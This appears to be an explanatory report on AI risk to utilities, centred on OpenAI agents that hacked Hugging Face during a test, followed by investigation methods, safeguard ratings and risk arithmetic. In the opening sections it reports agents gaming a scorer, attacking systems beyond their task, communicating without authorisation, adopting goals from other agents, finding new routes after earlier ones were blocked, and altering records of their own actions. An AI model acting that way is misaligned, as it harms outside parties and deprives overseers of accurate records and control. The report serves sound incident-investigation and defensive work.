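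Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the hacking, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method and fail them. Many then looked for ways to fool it. The scorer did not check the method, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

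### Five descriptions of one event

OpenAI's description of the event changed within five weeks. Its July announcement, under the heading "Security", called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" but also mentioned a need to strengthen the models' alignment. In August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It identified four patterns of misalignment: gaming the reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorization, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI had also found that training sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating and probing, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

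The two descriptions are compatible. "Security incident" describes what happened to Hugging Face's computers, and "misalignment" describes why the agents did it.

Before the August reports came out, the blogger Scott Alexander had argued that the incident was a case of misalignment. His Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several mitigating facts, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. He accepts that in one sense the AI did what OpenAI told it to do, but replies that "that's how misalignment was always going to work". He compares the incident to a thought experiment in which someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it destroys the world to do so. He thinks that training agents to complete tasks gives them goals based on success, and that this incident is a textbook example of an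 AI pursuing such a goal in a way its makers did not intend.

In a late July essay, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, blamed the incident on OpenAI's "sloppiness". He explained that a language model only generates text, which a separate control program turns into actions. The model proposed an odd but rational plan, and the program carried it out. He argued that such systems are meant to break through restrictions, so there was no rogue agent and no surprising new ability. He cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been training its models more aggressively to catch up with Anthropic and had received warnings that this could lead to a hacking incident.

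Other critics stressed OpenAI's responsibility without necessarily rejecting the idea of misalignment. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard says that the test seemed neither well isolated nor well monitored. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, says of companies that build AI, "You have to be able to contain it." After OpenAI published its full account, IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focused on how the company had reacted to the warning signs.

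The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* calls the event a "malfunction" that qualifies as a disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI system wrote the entry, which carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry should not count as an expert judgment, but researchers who take their statistics from the monitor may still copy its label.

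### Disagreements about facts

The August reports resolved several of the disagreements about what happened. In July, Alexander wrote that OpenAI had not released the information needed to tell whether the model knew it was doing wrong. The transcripts now show that at least some agents recognized the problem. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside its intended scope, then noted that its goal was a solution. METR found similar reasoning in other agents that joined the attack. Platformer reported that METR found only three to six examples of agents that briefly considered alerting a human.

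An agent's written reasoning does not always reveal why it acted, but these remarks make it hard to argue that all the agents thought Hugging Face was part of the exercise. Under DeepMind's definition, which depends on whether an AI knowingly causes harm, the remarks are strong evidence of misalignment rather than a mistake.

Evidence about deception also changed. In July, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan (2026), for *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the incident showed no sign of scheming or trying to mislead users. METR later found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had altered these records in some places, though only on a small scale.

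OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. OpenAI may keep a separate record that the agents could not reach, in which case both statements could be true. OpenAI also reports little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, since their target was the automated grader. That partly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh, but an altered transcript would mislead an investigator even if the agent had meant to fool only the grader.

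The agents' aim is still partly disputed. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions online and tried to steal them from Hugging Face, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Either aim would count as specification gaming, but the difference matters for prevention. Removing the answers from Hugging Face might have stopped an attempt to steal them, but not an attempt to study the scorer.

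METR's account also qualifies Ó hÉigeartaigh's point that the models never deviated from the goal of completing the test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and OpenAI quotes one that noted it had drifted from its original exercise into work for a "swarm". Most of this work was still meant to help pass the test, so it is weak evidence for a lasting goal beyond it. But it does show that an agent can pick up a new objective from other agents without a human attacker.

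The facts support Newport and the other critics on OpenAI's conduct. An internal team saw some of the unauthorized activity in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After a wider break-in caused an outage, OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed testing on July 7, but those leading the response did not understand why the agents' communication was significant. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models on July 20, a week after the attack ended. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

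### Disagreements about words

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had read the same transcripts. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated. Hobbhahn told the same magazine that it "was definitely rogue". They were using different meanings of the word. Alexander cites a third meaning from Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

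| Meaning of "rogue" | Does the incident fit? |
|---|---|
| Has malicious aims of its own | No good evidence of this |
| Goes far beyond what its developer intended | Yes |
| Has escaped its servers and is evading human control | No, because OpenAI could still find the models and shut them down |

Newport and Alexander also disagree less than they appear to. Newport argues that a language model cannot develop malicious intent, but misalignment does not require malice, and he writes that plans from language models are "often misaligned with our intentions". They mainly disagree about what the incident implies. Newport expects careful companies to be able to contain such systems, while Alexander wonders what a more capable model would do to hide its actions or avoid being switched off. Neither an agreed definition nor the July transcripts can settle this disagreement.

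"Malfunction" is the least helpful label because it also covers very different events. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests. The company found these incidents in six of 141,006 test runs (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left Claude connected to the internet. Claude treated the systems it found as part of the exercise.

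If that account is complete, the Anthropic incidents were accidents caused by bad deployment. Claude had false information, whereas some of OpenAI's agents recognized that they were attacking an outsider. Yet OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also uses the label "malfunction". A reader who saw only the labels would not learn that Anthropic mainly needed to correct its test setup, while OpenAI also needed to change how it trained its models.

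### Three questions about the Hugging Face intrusion

The first question is whether a person intended the harm. There is no evidence that anyone did. OpenAI told the models to attack test targets, which did not include Hugging Face, so the intrusion was not misuse.

The agents pursued their task in a way that OpenAI had not intended, which makes the event misalignment. Events after the July outage support this. OpenAI had blocked the earlier routes, but agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet by July 8. Finding another route is a sign of goal-directed misbehavior, but this was not a controlled experiment. The main model had trained during a period when agents were using such channels, so it may have learned to look for them habitually.

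Error and bad deployment also contributed. OpenAI gave the agents tasks with no solution, failed to isolate them and missed warnings. The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. If someone had corrected them, they might have left Hugging Face alone, but they could still have cheated by submitting the answers they already had. This mistake helps explain the attack, but the agents' aim of passing by illegitimate means did not depend on it.

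The event was therefore a mix of misalignment and accident. Critics who blame OpenAI and those who blame the models' goals each describe one part of it.

OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That is good news for ordinary users, but because OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, the result does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

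### How far Hugging Face is from a water plant

Hugging Face probably doesn't qualify as critical infrastructure, the term the OECD monitor uses, since a week without it would mainly inconvenience people who build AI. One could argue that it should qualify because so many companies now depend on it. That depends partly on how the term is defined and partly on what would stop working without the platform. In either case, the harm that the companies disclosed was mostly stolen credentials and data and unauthorized control of servers, rather than a loss of service.

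The incident is strong evidence about the agents' behavior, and it shows that AI agents can break into a professionally run company without a human directing them. Those skills could get an agent through a utility's office network. But the agents never had to understand a pumping station, send a command to a PLC or get past an interlock, and no one lost water or power, so the incident provides almost no evidence of how much physical damage they could do.

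An incident at an AI company can also be easier to investigate than one at a utility. OpenAI could give METR about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 of their messages and files. Many utilities run equipment that keeps no error log, and a small water system like those that hackers attacked in the summer of 2026 may have no one who could interpret such transcripts.

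### Proposals for investigating AI agents

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed a standard way to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, AI companies would keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the industry in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

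Investigators would first establish the scope of the misbehavior, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the root cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the company's planned remedies addressed that cause. Outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they would also test whether removing parts of the training data changed the behavior. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which is reasonable given that the official inquiry into the Iberian blackout took almost a year.

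METR's own work at OpenAI fell well short of this. Earlier incidents during training were outside its scope, so the findings about how training encouraged the cheating come from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyze it. They admit they considered whether harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, though they stand by their conclusions.

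A utility or regulator would have little reason to count on access that depends on a company's goodwill, though such access is better than none. A legislature can demand records instead. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the intrusion in September. METR's president submitted written testimony to the Senate that month.

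*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a more technical method called model forensics. After catching a bad action, investigators would try equally hard to clear the model and to build a case against it. The method relies on rerunning the incident, which requires a saved copy of the full message history and of the files as they were at the time. Even then, an exact rerun may be impossible if the agent used live outside services, although another AI model might simulate their responses.

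OpenAI says in its technical report that agents' behavior does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, so different teams may each see only part of the problem. The company plans to define which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who has the authority to stop a test. Utilities would need similar rules, because a control-room operator who sees an agent behave strangely may not know whether to call the security team, the maintenance crew or the vendor.

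### Records an investigator would need

Suppose the Illinois pump failure happened again today, at a station where an AI agent can start and stop the pumps. The pump switches on and off 140 times in one night and burns out. The agent may have been following an attacker's instructions, pursuing a badly chosen target or responding to a broken sensor. It may also have played no part in the failure.

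| Record | What it helps to establish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Every command, with its time and origin | Who or what acted, and whether it acted before the damage | The Russian login was five months older than the Illinois pump failure |
| Instructions, including everything the agent read | Whether it was obeying its operator, an outsider or neither | Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access |
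| Permissions and accounts | Whether the action broke a limit, and who could have taken it | A shared password hid who was connected at Oldsmar |
| Sensor data from independent sources | What was physically happening | Stuxnet's victims saw normal readings |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether later tests use the same system | A vendor may have updated the model since |
| The agent's written reasoning | Possible explanations to test | Some OpenAI agents recognized that they were exceeding their task |

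The investigator starts with the command log. If it contains 140 start commands from the agent's account, the investigator still has to check that nobody else was using the account. If it contains none, the fault may lie in the PLC or the pump's wiring, unless someone has altered the log.

An agent should not be able to edit the only record of its actions. OpenAI's agents tried to change theirs. In October, METR recommended that companies protect their monitoring tools as strictly as their most important security systems. A utility could copy each command to a separate computer that accepts new entries but no changes. It should also compare the commands with physical evidence, such as a pump's electricity use, which an agent cannot falsify unless it also controls the meter.

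Restoring service can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had compromised in early July, it cleared the messages the agents had been leaving for one another, though it had kept a copy of the old storage. A water utility has less time because people need water. Its staff should restart the pumps by hand immediately. If it doesn't delay the restart, they should also save the agent's memory, settings and files before anyone resets it. The utility's contract should require the vendor to keep the old model available for testing, because the next update could otherwise make a rerun impossible.

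With those records, engineers can recreate the night in a simulator and change one condition at a time. If the rapid switching stops when they correct a faulty level sensor, the failure was probably an accident. If it stops when they delete a maintenance ticket that contains a stranger's instructions, they should look for an attacker. If neither change has an effect, but removing a bonus for keeping the tank at an exact level stops the switching, the agent was probably gaming its target.

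Rare behavior takes many more runs to explain. If the agent burned out the pump in 60 of 100 reruns, a drop to 2 in 100 after a change would be convincing evidence that the change made a difference. If it did so in only 1 percent of reruns, 100 runs without a failure would be weak evidence, because that would happen about 37 percent of the time even if the change had no effect. The engineers would need about 300 runs without a failure to bring that chance down to 5 percent. If they can't reproduce the failure, they should leave the cause open. The cause of the Oldsmar incident also remains unsettled on the public evidence.

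## Which safeguards work against which pathway

A utility has to choose its safeguards before anything goes wrong, and investigators can take months afterward to establish a cause. The table rates ten safeguards, assuming the utility or the AI developer carries out each one competently. The ratings are judgments because there are few measurements to base them on.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Attack on an AI system | Misalignment | Accident |
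|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Patching | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Limits on access to capable models | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Testing and staged deployment | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Alignment training | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Restricted permissions | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Monitoring | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
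| Physical interlocks | Strong, if out of reach | Strong, if out of reach | Strong, if out of reach | Strong |
| Manual operation | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Recovery plans | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |

Network isolation keeps out intruders who have to come through the office network, as well as AI agents running on that network, whether misaligned or mistaken. It doesn't stop an agent that already runs the pumps, or false data from a sensor that the controller has to read. However, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance on disconnecting vital systems, warns that isolated equipment may miss patches, and that staff who carry data in on removable drives may bring malware with it.

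Patching closes flaws that a human attacker or a misaligned agent could use to break into other computers. It does not change an agent's goals, and no patch fully removes the risk of prompt injection. A rushed patch can also cause an accident.

Limits on access to capable models hinder attackers who depend on a company's model, but not those who download an open-weight one. These limits do little about misalignment or accidents, because a utility is a legitimate customer and would still have access. They also do little to prevent attacks on the utility's own AI, since an attacker can falsify a sensor reading without a capable model.

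Testing works best against accidents because a faulty forecasting model, unlike some AI agents, can't detect a test and change its behavior. It is weak against misuse because attackers use their own AI, which the utility can't test.

Alignment training gets only a partial rating even against misalignment, because training can reward the wrong behavior, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face intrusion. It helps somewhat against misuse, because developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and against attacks, because they can train models to ignore instructions hidden in data. It doesn't prevent accidents caused by a controller relying on an out-of-date map.

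Restricted permissions work most reliably against accidents, because an agent that has made an error doesn't usually look for a way around a missing permission. A hijacked or misaligned agent might, as Codex did when it raised its own permissions to write a file. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, with limits that hold even if the model is misaligned.

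Monitoring can catch a forecasting model's gradual drift, since nothing is hiding it. Intruders are harder to spot. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national cyber response team, describes a December 2025 attack on a Polish plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Security software blocked the data-wiping malware, but there had been signs of suspicious activity months earlier. Shah and colleagues caution that an AI agent may learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it if developers use a monitor's findings to train it.

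Manual operation works against misuse, misalignment and accidents, provided that staff still have the skill and a switch that the AI can't override. After hackers attacked the water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, workers ran the system by hand and customers still had water. Water Online (2025) warns that this fallback is temporary, because it depends on old analog equipment that utilities are replacing with networked controls.

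Recovery plans are less dependable when the cause of the failure is still present. An attacker may remain in the network after staff restore a water utility's pumps, and a misaligned model restored from a backup will have the same goal as before.

### Two interlocks that fail together

Engineers often install two interlocks so that one can back up the other. Suppose that each fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is:

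0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Real interlocks are rarely that independent. Two identical switches may come from the same bad batch or corrode in the same damp cabinet, or one technician may set both of them wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A widely used model describes it with a single number, β (beta), the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause and so disable the other component too. If β is 5 percent, the calculation becomes:

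- both fail from a shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- both fail separately: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- total: about 0.00005, or one in 20,000

The pair is therefore about 50 times as likely to fail as simple multiplication would predict, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a third identical interlock would barely help. If all three failed independently, the chance of total failure would fall to one in a billion, but if the shared cause disables all three, it stays at about one in 20,000. The utility would do better to make the two interlocks different, for example by using another manufacturer's sensor in one of them and having a different crew maintain it.

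Even a β of 5 percent may be optimistic. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of β from 11 to 20 percent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 percent in an industry handbook. At the 12 percent they suggested for shutdown valves, two interlocks would fail together about once in 8,300 demands. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups.

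The share also depends on the type of cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents estimates from US nuclear plants using a related measure. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the estimated chance that a failure disables two pumps at once is about 1.1 percent overall and 3.5 percent when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris.

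The nuclear database behind these estimates sorts causes of failure into component, design, environment, human and other. The human category covers accidental actions, poor maintenance and faulty procedures. No category covers sabotage, which is reasonable for a record of ordinary failures, but the estimates therefore don't account for deliberate attacks on the equipment.

### When one actor can disable both

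In 2017, an attacker broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and moved through its office and control networks to the safety system. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that the malware was designed to give the attacker complete remote control of the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, several of the controllers detected it, and the plant shut down safely. The owners could not have used records of worn-out parts to estimate how likely an attacker was to reach the safety system, or to make a mistake once there.

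An invented example shows how far apart the two kinds of risk can be. A plant needs its interlocks once every ten years on average, and both fail together once in 20,000 demands. The yearly chance of a dangerous failure is:

0.1 × 0.00005 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000

Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that an attacker reaches both interlocks, and that half of such attackers can disable them and then create the dangerous condition:

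0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200

The second risk is 1,000 times as high as the first. A pair of interlocks ten times as reliable would reduce only the first risk, because the second does not depend on how often interlocks fail by themselves. The random-failure calculation is valid only if a broken interlock and a dangerous condition coincide by chance, but an attacker can cause both and choose when.

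A capable misaligned agent could also disable the interlocks if they block its goal and it can reach them. It may not need to disable them if, like Xia's safety gate, they fail to stop some unsafe actions.

An agent can also make the figure misleading without trying to defeat any safeguard. Suppose a water controller gains a little by pushing the pressure up to the limit, does so 27 times a day, and relies on the interlocks to stop it. That places roughly 10,000 demands a year on the interlocks instead of one every ten years. If the chance of a double failure stayed at one in 20,000 each time, the chance of at least one within a year would be about 40 percent. Staff might notice the first broken interlock before the second one failed, but only if they were checking.

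### Engineering that starts from the worst consequence

An engineer could reasonably object that a utility doesn't need to distinguish between misuse, misalignment and accident. If a tank must never overflow, she can install a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the liquid gets too high. The switch contains no software, so it works the same way whether the command to keep pumping came from a criminal, an agent that made a mistake or an agent with a goal of its own.

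Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, has turned this idea into a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, describe its four phases:

1. The team decides how much harm would be unbearable, for example a transmission outage that costs more than $1 million to repair. It lists events that could cause such harm and ranks them by criteria such as the area affected, the duration and the danger to people.
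2. It maps the systems behind the worst events and looks for places where the organization trusts something without checking it.
3. It works out what an attacker would need to know and do to cause each event.
4. It changes the equipment or the process so that nobody can cause the event through a computer. If that isn't possible, it looks for ways to detect an attack, contain it and recover.

The team assumes that the attacker has every password and the necessary tools, and understands the process. It therefore spends little time on whether anyone intends to attack, which is usually the hardest thing to estimate.

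The method is aimed at sabotage, and the team drops any event that nobody could cause by computer, but its protections should cover much more. If a float switch can withstand an expert who controls the whole network, it can also withstand a misaligned agent with the same access or an agent that has misread a set point. This makes the objection strong. A small utility that can afford only one improvement this year should probably start by protecting against its worst consequence and consider the pathways later.

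The float switch comes from Miller and Freeman's *CCE Phase 4* (2020). They call the approach a "triage activity" and accept that preventing the harm is sometimes impossible or undesirable. They also warn that a design change can introduce new risks. For instance, a float switch that sticks could stop the pump when the tank is nearly empty.

Some dangerous actions are also normal functions of the equipment. Freeman and colleagues give the example of malware that spreads between smart meters and uses their built-in ability to disconnect customers. The utility could remove that ability, but then it would have to send a worker for every disconnection.

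### Where the cause still matters

A float switch acts at a fixed height, but many interlocks are small computers whose limits an engineer can edit. The Siemens PLCs that attackers targeted in 2026 included safety controllers of this kind. An editable limit may work almost as well as a fixed one against a sensor fault or a bad forecast. Against an attacker or an agent that benefits from changing the limit, it is only as good as the protections against editing it. The FBI recommends keeping safety controllers on an isolated network, controlling the physical keys used to reprogram them, and sounding an alarm whenever a key is in the programming position. How much a utility should spend on these measures depends largely on whether it expects a person or an agent to try to change the limits.

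Interlocks act when a reading crosses a threshold, so they can't prevent damage that builds up below it. An AI controller that lets a transformer run a few degrees too hot every evening could shorten its life by years without tripping a relay. The right response depends on the cause. If the controller has the wrong temperature rating, an engineer can correct it. If the controller is rewarded for saving on cooling, correcting the rating won't help, and blocking that saving may lead it to cut back on something else. If an intruder is altering the temperature readings, the controller's settings and objective may both be fine.

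The attacker who hit the large Polish heating plant also damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms the same day. CERT Polska found recurring weaknesses across the sites, such as default passwords. In two cases the attacker disabled protection relays as well as ordinary controllers. Operators lost remote control of many sites at once, but the farms kept generating, and even losing all of them would not have destabilized the grid that day.

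Consequence-driven engineering addresses the danger of many sites failing together. Freeman and colleagues tell teams to look for identical devices in many places, because a utility may not have enough workers to replace them all. The cause still determines which sites fail together. An attacker can reach every site that shares a password, a faulty update affects every site that installs it, and a model's unintended goal affects every site that runs the model. Using a different password at each site would not protect against the faulty update or the unintended goal.

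After a random failure, staff can usually replace the broken part and restart. Freeman and colleagues note that after an attack, an organization may not be able to run the same system again because the risk of a second attack is too high. The right first step can also depend on the cause. Cutting off a vendor's remote access is a good way to contain an intruder, but if the vendor's own model is faulty, this also shuts out the people best able to correct the model.

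The attack on a second Polish heating plant the same month shows that operators can do a lot before they know the cause of an incident, but also why they still need to find it. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at the plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators responded quickly and kept the heat on before anyone knew how the attackers had got in.

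It took investigators more than three months to find out that the attackers had come through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. CERT Polska then surveyed other organizations with similar networks, found that the same settings were common in Poland, and issued recommendations for fixing them. Those organizations could not have learned of the problem from a float switch at the first plant.

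## Estimating the probability of each pathway

A utility that has installed its float switch still has to divide the rest of its budget among protections against attackers, errors and unintended goals in AI systems. The right split depends partly on how likely each is to cause an outage, and estimates of the three probabilities rest on very different kinds of evidence.

### A formula for each pathway

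The following numbers are invented and describe one utility that lets an AI system control some of its equipment.

For misuse, expected harm is again the product of attempts, chance of success and average severity. Leaving out severity gives the expected number of outages:

expected outages = attempts × P(success)

If attackers try 10 times a year and each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of causing an outage, the utility has about a 2 percent chance of an outage each year.

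These terms change because attackers adapt. If the utility halves their chance of success, the formula gives 1 percent. But if the attackers then automate their work and try 20 times instead of 10, the risk returns to 2 percent. They might also attack another town instead, which would lower this utility's risk without lowering the region's. An analyst therefore has to estimate how attackers will respond to the new defenses.

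The formula for accidents has no opponent in it:

expected outages = exposure × failure rate × P(protection fails)

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the AI to cause harm. Suppose the controller sends 10,000 commands a year, one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and protective devices fail to stop 5 percent of those. The result is 0.05 outages a year, or about a 5 percent chance of one. The 5 percent failure rate has to allow for devices that fail together, as the two interlocks did. Otherwise, these numbers are fairly stable until someone updates the model or conditions change.

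Misalignment requires a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(outage) = P(unintended goal) × P(access, if so) × P(harmful action this year, if both) × P(nobody stops it, if all three)

Multiplying probabilities of 20, 50, 10 and 50 percent gives 0.5 percent. A catastrophe would need further conditions, such as access to many utilities and a system that keeps running when people try to switch it off.

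Most steps in this chain have little or no historical record to base an estimate on. Doubling all four inputs gives 8 percent and halving them gives 0.03 percent, and either set would be hard to prove wrong. A chain can also give too low an answer if people estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. For example, a controller that already has an unintended goal, access and a tendency to act on that goal may be better than most controllers at getting past its operators.

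| Term | Available data | What rests on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: attempts | Counts of publicly known attacks | Unreported attacks; the effects of AI and new defenses |
| Misuse: success | Laboratory tests, some incident reports | Success against a defended plant |
| Misuse: severity | Records of short, local outages | Harm from large or simultaneous attacks |
| Accident: exposure | The utility's own logs | Very little |
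| Accident: failure rate | Test and operating records | Conditions unlike those in the records |
| Accident: failure of protection | Maintenance records | Failures with a shared cause |
| Misalignment: unintended goal | Laboratory tests; incidents without a total number of uses | Whether this controller has one |
| Misalignment: access | The utility's list of permissions | Access the system could gain for itself |
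| Misalignment: harmful action | Almost none from infrastructure | Nearly everything |
| Misalignment: nobody stops it | Some tests of safeguards | Whether they hold against a system that works around them |

Analysts can easily put the wrong data into a formula, for example by treating the planning scores that Sabin reported as if they measured the chance that an attack succeeds.

### Combining the estimates

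If the three kinds of outage are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.995) ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 percent

Adding the three probabilities gives 7.5 percent, slightly too much, because it counts a year with two kinds of outage twice.

Accidents are by far the most common of the three pathways, but they may not be the most likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe is an event that causes more than 50 deaths, and that 0.1 percent of accidents, 1 percent of misuse outages and 10 percent of misalignment outages become one.

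| Pathway | Yearly chance of an outage | Share that become catastrophes | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Accident | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Misalignment | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |

Misalignment now ranks first and accidents last. The reasoning behind these shares is that staff can usually correct an error once they notice it, an attacker may choose the worst moment, and a misaligned controller may keep working against the repair. That is plausible, but no data support the 10 percent figure, and the new ranking depends on it.

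Fairly small changes to these estimates would make misuse the most likely cause of a catastrophe. This happens if 3 percent of successful attacks become catastrophes instead of 1 percent, which raises the yearly figure for misuse to 0.06 percent. It also happens if the share for misalignment is 3 percent instead of 10, or if the yearly chance of a misalignment outage is 0.1 percent instead of 0.5. Accidents would overtake misalignment only if their share were more than ten times as high. The utility can be fairly confident that accidents will cause most of its outages, but it can't tell from these numbers whether misuse or misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

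### Mixed cases and shared causes

Mixed cases are easy to count twice. Over 100,000 years of operation by utilities like this one, the table implies 20 catastrophes from misuse, 5 from accidents and 50 from misalignment, which add up to 75. But if 15 catastrophes involved an attacker exploiting a controller's unintended goal, a team studying misuse and a team studying misalignment would both count them, and the real total would be 60.

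The benefits of safeguards overlap in the same way. Ending misuse would prevent 20 catastrophes and ending misalignment would prevent 50, but ending both would prevent 55, not 70. Listing mixed cases in their own row avoids this double counting: 5 catastrophes from misuse alone, 35 from misalignment alone, 15 from both together and 5 from accidents.

Shared causes undermine the assumption of independence. Suppose that in one year out of five, a vendor rushes out an update that weakens security, introduces errors and rewards the wrong behavior. In those years, the chance of an outage is 6 percent from misuse, 17 percent from accidents and 2.1 percent from misalignment. In other years, it is 1, 2 and 0.1 percent. The long-run averages are still 2, 5 and 0.5 percent.

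For a single utility, the chance of at least one outage in a year falls only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.2 percent, but the chance of two or more kinds of outage in the same year more than doubles, from 0.13 to 0.31 percent. The effect on a region is much larger. If 100 utilities use the same vendor, about 24 of them will have an outage in a bad year and about three in any other year. Bad years come one year in five, and a regulator who hired only enough repair crews for the average of seven affected utilities would have far too few in those years.

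### Counting past attacks

A public count of attacks with physical effects is the nearest thing to a base rate for misuse. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 such attacks in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The count covers deliberate, publicly reported attacks that delayed production, damaged equipment or caused other physical harm in industry, transport and infrastructure. Ransomware gangs carried out most of them.

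Turning the figure of 57 into a yearly probability for one utility would require knowing how many sites were at risk. The figure also covers much more than utilities, including attacks on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and Russian meat plants. An attack that reached only office computers counted if it disrupted physical operations, and attacks counted whether or not the attackers used AI. The criteria exclude errors and equipment failures, so the count provides no accident rate to compare with the attack rate.

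Ginter and colleagues expect their count to be too low, because many victims never disclose an attack. Ginter's company, Waterfall, sells protection for industrial networks and would benefit if readers were alarmed, but the report lists every incident so others can check the count.

The trend is uncertain too. If attacks happened independently at a steady rate, a change as large as the one from 76 to 57 would occur by chance about one time in ten. The report also said that attacks by states and hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) combined had doubled. Dale Peterson's *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (2026) points out that the total rose from 7 to 14, with attacks by states falling from 6 to 3 and attacks by hacktivists rising from 1 to 11. Percentages based on such small numbers are little use for forecasting.

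### Models of AI-assisted attacks

Researchers can't tell from past counts how much AI will add to the risk, so some build the estimate from parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They calculated the chance of success from the probabilities of a series of steps, each conditional on the one before. They compared the risk without useful AI to the risk with the best AI of late 2025, and to the risk with an AI that could solve every task in two sets of hacking problems.

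Two of the nine scenarios concern infrastructure. In both, a highly skilled group gets from an office network into OT and sabotages a facility, which is small in one scenario and large in the other. To estimate the effect of AI in these two, the researchers used an LLM that played five different experts, and one human checked for implausible answers. They used the same method for every other scenario except one about ransomware, for which nine cybersecurity specialists made the estimates instead.

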